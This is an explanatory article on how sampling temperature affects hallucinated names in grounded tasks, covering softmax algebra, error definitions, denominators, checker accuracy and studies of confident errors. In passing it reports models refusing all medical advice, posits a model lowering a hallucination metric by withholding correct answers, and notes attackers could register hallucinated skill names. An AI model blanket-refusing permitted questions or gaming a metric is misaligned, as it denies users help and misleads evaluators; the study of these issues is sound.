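# Sampling temperature and hallucinated entities in grounded tasks

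## Temperature, grounded tasks and hallucinated entities

Sampling temperature controls how readily a language model picks a word other than the most probable next one. Low values make the output nearly the same on every run, and high values make it more varied. Language models also hallucinate, which means they produce fluent statements that no evidence supports. A common form is the hallucinated entity, a named thing that appears in an answer but is absent from the source it should have come from, or does not exist at all. It may be a person, court case, research paper or software package. Many developers believe that lowering the temperature is an easy way to get fewer invented names.

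### How a model picks its next word

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given the text so far, it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which usually holds tens of thousands of entries or more. A function known as the softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. Temperature enters at the softmax. If zᵢ is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of token i is

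pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where exp is the exponential function and the sum runs over every token j in the vocabulary. It follows that the ratio between the probabilities of any two tokens is exp((zᵢ − zⱼ) / T), so a higher T shrinks the advantage that a given lead in score confers.

Suppose the question is who signed a lease, and three names are in the running with scores of 4, 2 and 1. (For simplicity, each name is a single token and the rest of the vocabulary has negligible scores.) The formula gives these chances:

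| Temperature | Name with score 4 | Name with score 2 | Name with score 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 98.0% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 84.4% | 11.4% | 4.2% |
| 1.5 | 71.5% | 18.8% | 9.7% |

At T=1 the scores are unchanged, so the model samples from the distribution that its training produced. At T=1.5 the distribution is flatter, and the least likely name is more than twice as likely to be drawn as at T=1. The order of the candidates is the same at every temperature.

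At T=0 the formula would divide by zero, so software instead picks the highest-scoring token every time, which is called greedy decoding. Cohere's documentation page *Temperature* states that a temperature of 0 will always yield the same output. Anthropic's *Method*, a reference page for its Ruby library, warns that results at 0 are not fully deterministic. It is safer to assume Anthropic's version, because servers process many requests together, and tiny rounding differences can change which of two nearly tied tokens scores higher, after which the outputs diverge.

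Developers often combine temperature with truncation sampling, which removes improbable tokens before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Min-p sampling keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the most probable token's. In the lease example at T=1, a top-k of 2, a top-p of 0.9 and a min-p of 0.1 would each remove the third name. At T=1.5, the first two filters still remove it. If the software applies temperature first, min-p keeps it, because the cut-off drops to 7.1% and the third name's probability is 9.7%. Two experiments that report the same temperature can therefore use quite different samplers.

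Lowering the temperature can also cause problems. Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, can fall into loops at low temperatures and repeat the same thought. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) reports that providers usually suggest values between 0.6 and 1 for this reason. Arthur gave models 160 short puzzles, each asking which of two explanations better fits a story, and compared the length of their working with the reaction times of 120 people. For GPT-OSS-20B, a small model from OpenAI, the correlation was 0.41 with greedy decoding and 0.55 at T=1. For Qwen3-32B, it rose from 0.23 with greedy decoding to 0.32 at T=0.6, while a smaller gain for DeepSeek-R1 was not statistically significant. However, the higher-temperature figures average 10 or 25 runs per model, and averaging itself reduces noise,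 so the experiment cannot show that raising the temperature improved the reasoning. The results are still a reason not to treat T=0 as a model's natural default.

### Grounded, open-ended and constraint-satisfying tasks

Whether variety does harm depends on what counts as a good answer. In a grounded task, such as finding which party to a contract has to insure the goods, a supplied text or a checkable record of the world must support the answer. An open-ended task, such as writing a story, has many acceptable answers, and variety is part of the value. In a constraint-satisfying task, an answer is acceptable only if it meets stated conditions. For example, a programmer who asks for a software package to read a certain file format needs a package that exists.

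One request can belong to more than one of these kinds. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of 950 opening questions on law, medicine, research and coding. One of the coding questions asks for five Scala libraries that let the computers in a cluster keep each other up to date. The request is partly open-ended because many different lists would do, but every library listed has to exist, which can be checked in public package records. Variety among real libraries is harmless and may even be useful to the programmer, but variety that extends beyond them produces hallucinated entities.

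Fan and colleagues sort the coding errors by where the invented entity appears. A model may write an installation command for a package that does not exist, such as "pandas-pro", a plausible extension of the real package pandas. It may import a nonexistent package or component. It may also call a function that a real package lacks, or pass a real function an option it does not accept.

Fan and colleagues count an output as hallucinated when neither the supplied documents nor the knowledge stored in the model's parameters supports it. This definition is too lenient for document tasks. If a contract never names the insurer and a model fills in the right company from memory, the name would not count as a hallucination under this definition, but it is a hallucinated entity in an answer meant to be drawn from the contract. Fan and colleagues object that this stricter test partly measures instruction-following,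 since the model must confine itself to the supplied text when told to. That is a fair objection if the aim is to measure a model's tendency to make things up. It matters less to a lawyer who relies on the summary, for whom an outside name is an error whatever its cause.

A model can hallucinate without inventing an entity. One model in the same study cited a real paper about SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, but falsely described the questions as covering time-sensitive knowledge. The paper requires answers that do not change over time. Fan and colleagues include such errors in their overall hallucination rate, which was about 30% for Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, the best configuration they tested. That rate therefore does not measure invented names alone, and how researchers count those names affects every comparison between temperatures.

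### The common claim

Cohere gives the usual advice to use lower temperatures for tasks with a "correct" answer, such as question answering and summarization, and says that a high temperature means "more randomness and less grounding". It adds that a high temperature can keep a model from correctly using its documents in retrieval-augmented generation, which fetches relevant texts and places them in the prompt. Anthropic has similarly recommended values near 0 for analytical and multiple-choice work and near 1 for creative work.

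Cohere also says that a model becomes more confident in its predictions as a sequence gets longer, so the temperature can be much higher for a long prompt than for a short one. By that reasoning, a high temperature would do the least harm in grounded work on documents, because a contract or a bundle of retrieved documents makes a long prompt. Yet the same page warns specifically about such work. Cohere gives no measurements for either piece of advice.

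In the form in which it circulates among developers, the claim has grown to four parts:

- Raising the temperature increases the number of hallucinated entities.
- Small models suffer most from it.
- Large models gain little from it.
- Open-ended writing is different, because there variety is worth having.

These parts can be true or false independently, so each is tested separately below. They need testing because several studies from 2026 find small, mixed or even opposite effects between T=0 and T=1.

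The common claim that small models' errors climb faster with temperature is easy to confuse with a better-established one, that small models may invent more names at every temperature. Fan and colleagues cite earlier work by Ravichander and others, who found that larger models generally hallucinate less on tasks that call for an answer, though not necessarily on tasks where the right response is to decline. That finding concerns the level of error, not how it changes with temperature. If a small model's rate of invented names rose from 20% to 22% as the temperature increased, and a large model's rose from 5% to 7%, the small model would be worse throughout, but both rates would have risen by two points.

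A higher temperature also may not provide the variety expected in open-ended work. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026) compared ideas for fitness products from people and OpenAI's GPT-4o, collecting ten from each person and ten from each session with the model. At the default temperature of 1, the model's ideas were less diverse than the human ones, and the paper reports that raising the temperature does not close the gap. It attributes the gap to the way models pool knowledge. Each person draws on a narrow set of experiences that differs from other people's, so a birdwatcher might think of a hiking app that follows migration routes. Separate sessions with a model all start from the same pooled distribution. Raising the temperature flattens that distribution but does not give each session its own background. If this explanation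 is right, the exception for open-ended writing assumes an effect of temperature that may hold for wording but not for ideas.

### Who can still set the temperature

By late 2026, many users of the strongest commercial models cannot change the temperature. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, allows a request to include temperature or top-p only when its reasoning effort is "none", meaning that the model answers without reasoning first. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol have no such mode, so users cannot set their temperature. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept a temperature when reasoning is off. The guide does not cover the later GPT-6.2 models. With reasoning on, OpenAI also withholds log-probabilities, which outside researchers could have used to see how close a wrong name came to being chosen.

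Anthropic tells developers to omit temperature, top-p and top-k for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, as it did for Fable 5.1, and notes that some values make requests fail with an error. In the 7 October entry of its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), Anthropic also lists temperature among the settings that can trigger an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model for fast, high-volume work, and warns that programs written for the model's predecessor can break as a result. Older models have fewer restrictions. According to the 3 November entry, text that Claude Sonnet 4.6 generates at a non-default temperature may lack Anthropic's watermark. Even where Anthropic has offered the setting, its documented range has stopped at 1, so the higher temperatures used in some experiments are unavailable on Claude.

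Google is less strict and advises developers to leave Gemini 3 at its default temperature of 1.0. This is only a recommendation, and sample code in TanStack's *Moving Sampling Options into modelOptions*, a guide to a third-party programming library, sets Gemini 3.1 Pro to 0.3. The advice is for Gemini 3 and does not necessarily apply to Gemini 4.

Anyone running an open-weight model, whose parameters are free to download, can choose the temperature. TanStack shows where to put the sampling options for Ollama, a program for running such models on one's own computer. Researchers can run these models at temperatures well above the recommended range, as Arthur did with DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-32B at T=2.

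These restrictions mean that outside researchers can seldom vary the temperature on the most capable systems, though they can on open-weight models, older commercial models and current models that accept the setting with reasoning off. This particularly limits comparisons by model size. Luna, the cheapest OpenAI model in the GPT-6 guide, still accepts a temperature when it does not reason, but Astra, the most capable, never accepts one, so nobody outside the company can compare the two at a series of matched temperatures. Output may still be random after a provider withdraws the setting, because the provider still has to choose some way of picking each token, but customers can no longer see which.

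## How hallucinated entities are counted, and how to compare temperatures fairly

If a model still accepts a temperature setting, users can ask it the same questions at T=0 and T=1 and count the hallucinated entities in its answers. The count depends on which errors qualify, and the rate also depends on the denominator. A poorly chosen denominator can hide a real difference between temperatures, or produce one when the model is equally reliable at both.

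### Four errors that look alike

In the earlier example, a contract never names the insurer of a shipment. Instead of pointing that out, a model might give one of these names:

| Name in the answer | In the contract? | Exists? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invented insurance company | No | No | No |
| A real insurer with no part in the deal | No | Yes | No |
| The seller, who appears in the contract in another role | Yes | Yes | No |
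| The actual insurer, recalled from training data | No | Yes | Yes |

This example separates four errors that people often lump together. The broadest is a name absent from the source, which covers every answer in the table except the seller. A name that exists nowhere covers only the invented company. A real name that is the wrong answer covers the unconnected insurer and the seller. A correct name that the source does not support covers the actual insurer. The seller is a wrong answer but not a hallucinated entity, since the name is real and comes from the contract.

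*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) gives examples from questions that have no source document. In one, a model names Thomas Edison as the inventor of the telephone, which is a real name but the wrong one. In another, a model attributes the extinction of the "Parisian tiger", an animal that never existed, to the construction of the Eiffel Tower.

True but unsupported names can be as common as false ones. In *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) labelled 2,838 entities, including dates and numbers, in 800 news summaries by BART, an early summarization model. The articles did not support 862 of them, about 30%. Of these, 441 were true, and 421 were false or impossible to confirm. Checking against the articles alone would therefore have given about twice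 the error rate of checking against the facts. Cao and colleagues excluded from their experiments another 55 entities that misrepresented the article, for example by attaching one of its numbers to the wrong event.

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, state the difference formally. Let R be the reference text and c a claim in the answer. The answer is unfaithful if

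some c has R ⊭ c

and factually wrong if

some c has R ⊨ ¬c, or is specific and false

where R ⊭ c means that the reference does not support the claim, and R ⊨ ¬c means that it contradicts the claim. The two tests disagree about a correct answer that adds a true detail from outside the reference, which is unfaithful but not wrong. Faithfulness suits the contract, but on a trivia question with a one-line answer key it would penalize a model for knowing more than the key.

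### Aliases, misspellings and outside facts

In one example from Cao and colleagues' study, the article refers to "Mr Juncker" and BART's summary calls him "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". Cao and colleagues classify the first name and the title, neither of which is in the article, as factual hallucinations. The two should arguably be counted separately, because the full name is only an alias for the same man, while the title adds a new fact about him.

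Whether a misspelling matters depends on how the name will be used. A reader who sees "Junker" will still find the right politician, but a program that installs software by name will not correct the spelling. Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied the names of "skills", instruction files that AI agents download, in *Skills That Don't Exist*. One model repeatedly recommended "evernote-debug-bund" when the real skill was "evernote-debug-bundle". An attacker could publish a malicious skill under the shorter name, so it makes sense to count it as a hallucinated entity. Yuan and colleagues standardize capitals, spaces and punctuation before looking names up, so formatting differences do not count. Only 9.3% of the false names they found were close enough to a real one to pass for ordinary misspellings.

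A model may also correct the question without saying so. *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tested models on more than 60,000 terms and names made up by recombining parts of real ones. Asked about a "constantflow element", a model might explain a "constant flow element", which is only a spelling variant. Asked about "deathinducing excitation", it might describe the "death-inducing signaling complex", which is real but different. Jung and Gonen put this second case outside their framework because the explanation may well be accurate, though it could still mislead a user who doesn't notice the switch.

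Correct outside facts are hardest to classify when they contradict the source. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the supplied text gives 2001 as the year Google was founded, and the model answers 1998. The answer is correct but unfaithful to the text, and in a grounded task it should count as an error, because a summary that silently corrects its source misreports it. *FaithBench* (2024), a test of summaries, has separate labels for "benign" hallucinations, which are true but absent from the article, and questionable ones. Its human annotators agreed poorly on both. An experimenter should therefore decide how to count each kind of case before the first run, and report true outside facts separately from false ones.

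### Choosing a denominator

Suppose an experimenter asks ten questions five times each. The model always answers nine of them correctly, with a different name for each. The tenth has no true answer, and the model always gives an invented name. At T=0 it repeats the same name five times, and at T=1 it invents five different names. The last two columns show what would happen at T=1 if the model declined to answer the tenth question on two of the five runs, or if the experimenter discarded two of those answers because they were malformed.

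| False names as a share of | T=0 | T=1 | T=1, two abstentions | T=1, two discards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All answers | 5/50 = 10% | 5/50 = 10% | 3/50 = 6% | 3/48 = 6.3% |
| Names emitted | 5/50 = 10% | 5/50 = 10% | 3/48 = 6.3% | 3/48 = 6.3% |
| Distinct names | 1/10 = 10% | 5/14 = 36% | 3/12 = 25% | 3/12 = 25% |
| Answers to the question with no true answer | 5/5 = 100% | 5/5 = 100% | 3/5 = 60% | 3/3 = 100% |

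The model is wrong equally often in the first two columns, but the distinct-name rate more than triples. This rate depends on the number of runs. With one run per question it would be 10% at both temperatures, and with 20 runs it would be 10% at T=0 and 69% at T=1. Yuan and colleagues count distinct names because they study attacks, and an attacker could register each false name. The distinct-name rate is a poor measure for comparing temperatures because it mixes the frequency of errors with the variety of outputs, and temperature is meant to change that variety.

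The per-answer and per-name rates are the same here only because each answer contains one name. If a single answer lists five software libraries and one does not exist, the per-answer rate is 100% but the per-name rate is 20%.

The bottom row is the fabrication rate, the share of questions with no true answer to which the model nevertheless gives a specific one. Its advantage is that any specific answer must be wrong, but it is sensitive to wording. Jung and Gonen's six main models failed 16.2% of the time when asked whether a made-up thing exists, and 33.4% of the time when asked what it means. A low rate can also mean that the model refuses a whole category of questions. In *HalluLens* (2025), Google's Gemma models score 0% on invented medicines because they refuse to give any medical advice. A response that declines the question can still contain false information. Jung and Gonen inspected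 64 such responses and found false information about related things in 11 of them.

### What "hallucination rate" can mean

Published hallucination rates often use different denominators, and the choice can change which model looks better. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) divides wrong answers by all questions, and separately reports the error rate among answered questions. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) divides wrong answers by all questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined. On that measure, GPT-5 at high reasoning effort had a rate of 81% and Claude 4.5 Haiku had 26%. Their accuracies were 39% and 16%, so they answered about 49% and 22% of all questions wrongly. Excluding declined questions and partly correct replies, about 56% of GPT-5's answers and 58% of Haiku's were wrong.

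A model can also lower its rate on Jackson and colleagues' measure by withholding correct answers. If it gets 50 questions out of 100 right, gets 30 wrong and declines 20, its rate is 60%. If it then declines ten of the questions it had got right, its rate falls to 50%, even though it still gives 30 wrong answers.

Differences in how often models abstain can dominate a comparison even with a simpler denominator. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B were each right 38.80% of the time, but Llama's hallucination rate was 30.00% and Gemma's was 58.67%, because Llama declined to answer far more often. The measured rate also depends on how abstentions are detected. *MedMemoryBench* (2026) looks for common refusal phrases, so a refusal in unusual words would count as a hallucination. Higher temperatures make wording more varied, so with this kind of detection the measured hallucination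 rate could rise even if only the phrasing had changed.

Malformed output raises a similar problem. Yuan and colleagues say they exclude web addresses, file paths and other strings that cannot be skill names, but the totals behind their published rates still include these strings. For one agent running Ministral-3 8B, they found 2,994 false names among 4,830 strings, a rate of 62.0%. Without the 560 malformed strings, the rate would be 70.1%. If malformed output becomes more common at one temperature, keeping it in the total will make that temperature look safer.

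### A fair comparison, step by step

1. Use the same prompts at every temperature, word for word, with the same model version and software.
2. Fix top-k, top-p and min-p, or switch them off, and publish the values. Keep the limit on answer length fixed as well.
3. Run each prompt several times at each temperature, including T=0. In a study of 35 models by Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, one model at T=0 had a fabrication rate of 24.01% on one server and 21.63% on another of the same type.
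4. For each prompt, average the runs at each temperature and subtract one average from the other. Then compute a confidence interval over these differences.
5. Report abstentions, malformed output and answers cut off by the length limit as separate rates. Some of Roig's models ran into the limit far more often at T=0 than at T=1, so dropping such answers would remove more from one side of the comparison.

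The fourth step prevents the most common statistical mistake, which is counting repeated answers to a prompt as independent samples. For n prompts whose differences have standard deviation s, the 95% interval is the average difference plus or minus 1.96 × s/√n. A hundred prompts with 20 runs each produce 2,000 answers per temperature, but n is still 100, because answers to the same prompt tend to be right or wrong together. Questions about the same document are related in the same way, so the experimenter should treat them as a cluster. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that accounting for clustering tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, calculates intervals for paired prompts and repeated answers.

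Miller also shows how many runs are worth paying for. If V is the variance in difficulty between prompts and S is the average variance between runs of the same prompt, then the variance of a score from K runs of n prompts is

(V + S/K) / n

More runs reduce only the second term. In Miller's example, the chance of a right answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the prompts, which gives V = 1/12 and S = 1/6. Going from one run to two cuts the variance by a third, and going to four cuts it by half. No number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds, so reducing it further requires more prompts.

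Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove the variation between runs. For one-word true-or-false answers, greedy decoding (T=0) turns a 60% chance of being right into certain success and a 40% chance into certain failure. In the same example, V triples to 1/4. With four runs of each prompt, the score at T=0 would have twice the variance of the score at T=1, so an experiment that includes T=0 may need more prompts.

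### The trap of asking which temperature won

Some experimenters test several temperatures and count how often each gives the lowest error rate. If they test 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1, and temperature has no effect, each setting should give the lowest rate about a quarter of the time. A non-zero temperature will therefore give the lowest rate about 75% of the time, because three of the four settings are non-zero.

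Roig tested these four settings and reports that a non-zero temperature gave the lowest fabrication rate in 53% of 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. He concludes that T=0 can increase hallucination for most models. The count does not support that conclusion, because 53% is well below the 75% expected if temperature had no effect.

It does not show that T=0 is safer either. The 75% figure assumes that the four results are equally noisy and vary independently. But greedy decoding makes each answer all or nothing, so the T=0 result may differ noticeably from the other three, which may be close together. T=0 could then be best nearly half the time and worst nearly half the time, even if temperature had no effect on average. Counting how often T=0 came last would help distinguish this from a real advantage.

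Comparing T=0 with the best non-zero setting also exaggerates the size of any benefit. If three settings have the same true error rate and their measured rates vary with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the lowest will be about 0.85 points below the true rate on average. An experimenter can avoid this by choosing a single comparison in advance, such as T=0 against T=1, or by picking the best temperature on half of the prompts and measuring its benefit on the other half.

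### How reliable the checkers are

Checking thousands of names by hand is slow, so most experimenters use software. The simplest method is a string match, which looks for each name in the source. In Cao and colleagues' test, word overlap was 92.93% accurate at deciding whether an entity came from the article, but only 81.25% accurate at deciding whether it was true. A string match can also reject an alias, and it would accept a name from the source in the wrong role, such as a shipment's seller named as its insurer.

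For software, a registry lookup is more direct, provided it uses the right registry. Of the 5,669 false skill names that Yuan and colleagues found, 851 matched real packages on PyPI or npm, the main registries for Python and JavaScript, though none was a real skill. A web search is less reliable because it can find many pages about a plausible phrase that nobody has used as a skill name. Asking a model whether a name is real hardly works, since models judging their own suggestions had a balanced accuracy of 51%, compared with 50% for guessing. Registries also change, so an experimenter should check the output from every temperature against a registry copy from the same date.

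Without a registry to check, it is harder to show that an entity does not exist. Jung and Gonen counted a term as made up if it appeared nowhere in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. In later checks on a subset of the terms, a web search flagged 4.6% as existing, and 6.9% had variants that did appear in the collection. Removing these terms did not change the findings.

Long answers also require entity extraction, which finds the names to check. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) used Claude 4 Sonnet with web search to both extract and check entities. They tested it on 100 passages with 904 inserted errors. On a separate sample, it agreed with a human 84% of the time, but the sample had only 50 entities, so that figure could be off by about ten points. The system also had trouble deciding where an entity ends,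 and sometimes marked whole phrases such as "at his residence in San Diego".

Valjakka and colleagues tested several other checkers on 900 answers to general-knowledge questions, with human labels for factual errors. The table pools their results and adds those of Obeso and colleagues, which come from a different task.

| Checker | Errors missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Text overlap with the reference (ROUGE-L) | 49% | 13% |
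| Model that tests whether the reference implies the answer | 1% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4, looking for unsupported claims | 1% | 76% |
| GPT-5.4, looking for false claims | 12% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, looking for unsupported claims | 11% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, looking for false claims | 14% | 11% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet with entity extraction and web search (Obeso and colleagues) | 19% | 16% |

GPT-5.4's false alarms fell from 76% to 15% when its instructions changed from checking whether the reference supported an answer to checking whether the answer was true. Many of the answers it had flagged were correct but went beyond the short reference. Claude Opus 4.7's false alarms changed much less, so two capable judges can apply different definitions even with the same instructions.

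Judges are most accurate when they are given the facts. Su, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unification of Hallucination Detection and Fact Verification for Large Language Models*, gave a judge the true answer and the evidence for it. Humans agreed with 97.42% of its hallucination labels and 99.02% of its non-hallucination labels. Judges are less accurate on difficult summaries. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), balanced accuracy on FaithBench ranged from 60.8% for Llama-3.1 8B to 84.0% for OpenAI's o3-mini-high. FaithBench consists of articles on which automatic detectors often disagreed, so ordinary summaries should be easier to judge.

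Even if a checker is equally accurate at every temperature, its errors make differences between temperatures look smaller. With the error rates that Obeso and colleagues measured, a doubling of the true rate from 5% to 10% would appear as a rise from about 19% to about 22%.

A checker can also produce a false difference between temperatures if its accuracy depends on style. When Valjakka and colleagues removed extra detail from answers, one judge's false alarms fell from 52.9% to 23.2%. If a higher temperature led a model to add more true detail, such a judge would report more hallucinations. The best protection is to have people label a sample of answers from each temperature, without knowing which temperature produced them, and to measure the checker's errors against those labels separately for each temperature.

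## How temperature changes the chance of a wrong name

Raising the temperature can make a model that usually gives the right name usually give a wrong one, or it can hardly change the error rate. The effect depends on how the model spreads its probability over the candidate names.

### The odds between two names

Dividing an exponent by T is the same as raising the whole expression to the power 1/T. The softmax ratio between two tokens, exp((zᵢ − zⱼ) / T), can therefore be written as

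pᵢ(T) / pⱼ(T) = (pᵢ(1) / pⱼ(1))^(1/T)

The odds between two tokens at temperature T are their odds at T=1 raised to the power 1/T. If the right name is 60 times as likely as a particular wrong name at T=1, it is 3,600 times as likely at T=0.5 and about 15 times as likely at T=1.5.

To find every token's probability at a new temperature, raise each T=1 probability to the power 1/T and divide the results by their sum.

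### How unlikely names add up

Dozens of wrong names with a 1% chance each can add up to a large chance of error, and raising the temperature can make it larger. Suppose a model has to name the author of a little-known novel. At T=1, the right name has a probability of 0.60 and forty wrong names have 0.01 each. At T=1.5, the weights before normalization are 0.60^(2/3) = 0.711 for the right name and 0.01^(2/3) = 0.046 for each wrong name. The forty wrong names add up to 1.857, so the chance of a wrong answer is 1.857 / (1.857 + 0.711), or 72%, even though each wrong name has less than a 2% chance.

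The table compares this unsure model with three others. The numbers are illustrative, and each name is a single token.

| Probabilities at T=1 | Outcome | T=0.5 | T=1 | T=1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure: right name 0.60, forty wrong names at 0.01 | Any wrong name | 1.1% | 40% | 72% |
| One rival: right name 0.60, one wrong name 0.40 | The wrong name | 31% | 40% | 43% |
| Sure: right name 0.97, thirty wrong names at 0.001 | Any wrong name | 0.003% | 3% | 23% |
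| Confidently wrong: one wrong name 0.70, right name 0.05, twenty-five other wrong names at 0.01 | The leading wrong name | 99% | 70% | 38% |
| Confidently wrong (same model) | The right name | 0.5% | 5% | 6.5% |

The unsure model and the model with one rival are both wrong 40% of the time at T=1, but temperature affects them very differently. If n wrong names are equally likely, and O is their combined odds against the right name at T=1, then their combined odds at temperature T are

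n^(1 − 1/T) × O^(1/T)

With one wrong name, the first factor is always 1. With forty wrong names, it is 1/40 at T=0.5 and about 3.4 at T=1.5. Temperature therefore has the most effect when the probability of error is spread over many names.

For the sure model, going from greedy decoding to T=1 adds only three percentage points of error, but going from T=1 to T=1.5 adds another twenty. An experiment that stops at T=1 could therefore show almost no effect in a model that would do badly at T=1.5. Spreading the same 3% of probability over 3,000 tokens instead of thirty would raise the chance of an error at T=1.5 to 59%, though many of those tokens would be word fragments and not plausible names.

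For the confidently wrong model, a higher temperature mostly replaces one wrong name with others. Between T=1 and T=1.5, the leading wrong name loses 32 points, and the 25 other wrong names gain almost all of those points. The chance of a wrong answer falls only from 95% to 93.5%. No temperature would raise the right name much above 6.5%, because at higher temperatures all 27 names approach an equal chance of 3.7%.

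A real set of questions will mix these cases. If a model is sure on 80 questions out of 100 and confidently wrong on the other 20, its expected error rate is 20.0% with greedy decoding, 19.9% at T=0.5, 21.4% at T=1 and 37.4% at T=1.5. The algebra is therefore consistent with the error rate changing little or even falling slightly between T=0 and T=1, and with it rising steeply above T=1.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates, 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01, on three attempts at the same question. All three were wrong, although the prompt said to answer only if the model knew the date. Greedy decoding would probably have repeated a single date, which would have looked more reliable but would not necessarily have been right.

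A sampler cannot easily distinguish uncertainty about a fact from harmless variety. *REAL Sampling* (Chang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) compares a model that has to name a film's screenwriter with one that is about to start a new sentence. Both next-token distributions can be flat, the first because the model lacks the fact and the second because many continuations are acceptable. Temperature acts only on the scores, so a setting that varies the phrasing also varies which screenwriter the model names.

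### How confident errors persist

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often models are confidently wrong by asking five pairs of open-weight models 22,267 short factual questions, using greedy decoding. Each pair had a base model, trained only to continue text, and a version trained further to follow instructions and match human preferences. They counted a wrong answer as a confident error if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95. The base models made between 38 and 104 confident errors each, and the further-trained versions made between 560 and 2,061 each.

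The extra training also produced more confident right answers. In one series of models built on Llama-3.1-8B, the share of questions with a confident error rose from 0.28% in the base model to 3.83% in the final version, while the share with a confident right answer rose from 6.49% to 24.62%. Temperature should affect both kinds of confident answer less than it affects an unsure model's answers, which may be one reason some recent experiments find little difference between T=0 and T=1.

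Huang and colleagues tested whether confident errors persist under repeated sampling. They took 1,000 such errors by the further-trained Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B and drew ten new answers to each question at several temperatures.

| Temperature | Mistral-7B: same wrong name | Mistral-7B: right name | Qwen3-8B: same wrong name | Qwen3-8B: right name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
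| 0.2 | 94.2% | 1.2% | 96.1% | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 82.6% | 3.8% | 86.8% | 2.6% |
| 0.7 | 68.4% | 7.1% | 72.3% | 5.9% |
| 1.0 | 44.1% | 12.4% | 49.5% | 10.8% |

At T=0.7, a common setting for chat, both models still gave the same wrong name about 70% of the time, and the right name appeared in at most 7.1% of samples. At T=1, Mistral gave the original wrong name in 44.1% of samples, the right one in 12.4%, and other answers in the remaining 43.5%. This resembles the illustrative case, where the leading wrong name loses probability mostly to other wrong names.

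The exact persistence figures may be unreliable. If a five-token answer has a mean token probability of 0.95, sampling at T=1 should repeat it at least 77% of the time (0.95⁵), but the reported figures are 44% and 50%. Longer answers might explain part of the gap. The paper also describes the T=0.7 figure inconsistently, once as a share of errors and once as a share of generated answers.

The experiment also cannot show that sampling at T=1 improves accuracy overall. It included only questions that greedy decoding got wrong, so the share of right names could only go up. In the main test, Mistral gave 1,366 confident wrong answers and 4,133 confident right ones. Correcting 12.4% of the wrong answers would add about 169 right answers, but sampling would cancel that gain if it made 4.1% of the confident right answers wrong. The temperature experiment included neither those right answers nor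 the less confident errors, which make up nearly 90% of each model's errors.

The right name appears so seldom partly because its first token scores too low. In the confident errors that Huang and colleagues examined, it averaged about 10 points below the winning token. With a gap of 10, the winning token is about 22,000 times as likely as the right one at T=1, and still nearly 800 times as likely at T=1.5. The right token ranked higher on general trivia, where its median rank was 6 for Mistral and 5 for Qwen, than on questions that included many obscure subjects, where it was 42 and 16. Among the tokens ranked second to fifth, 27% for Mistral and 39% for Qwen were punctuation or short fragments rather than names.

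Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026) note in *Toward Epistemic Stability*, a study of industrial uses of language models, that a low temperature reduces variation between runs but cannot prevent errors that come from missing or incorrect associations in the model's parameters. They therefore do not treat temperature as a way to reduce hallucinations.

### Names made of several tokens

Most names take several tokens, and temperature applies to each one. Suppose a first name and a surname are one token each, and the model gives the right token the same probability at each step as the sure model in the table. The chance that both are right is 0.97², or 94%, at T=1 and 0.766², or 59%, at T=1.5. A typical failure is a correct first name with the wrong surname, and the resulting name may belong to a different real person or to no one.

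The same multiplication applies to lists. If an answer contains ten single-token names and the model assigns the same probability to each, the chance that the whole list is right falls from 74% at T=1 to 7% at T=1.5. This assumes independent errors, but Freeman and colleagues point out that errors tend to cluster, because one early misunderstanding can cause errors in everything that depends on it. The true chance of a fully correct list can therefore be higher or lower.

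Huang and colleagues argue that the first token of a name largely settles which name a model gives, and that the rest follow almost automatically. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, found many exceptions. They asked nine instruction-tuned models 3,000 short questions each, using greedy decoding. In 16% to 47% of wrong answers, depending on the model, the tokens that could begin the right answer had a combined probability of at least 0.2.

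In about 80% of these cases, the model chose a token that could begin the right answer, then continued with something else. For example, it wrote Adam Levine instead of Adam Smith, and George Washington Carver, the agricultural scientist, instead of George Washington, the president. Errors of this kind made up 12% to 37% of all wrong answers, depending on the model.

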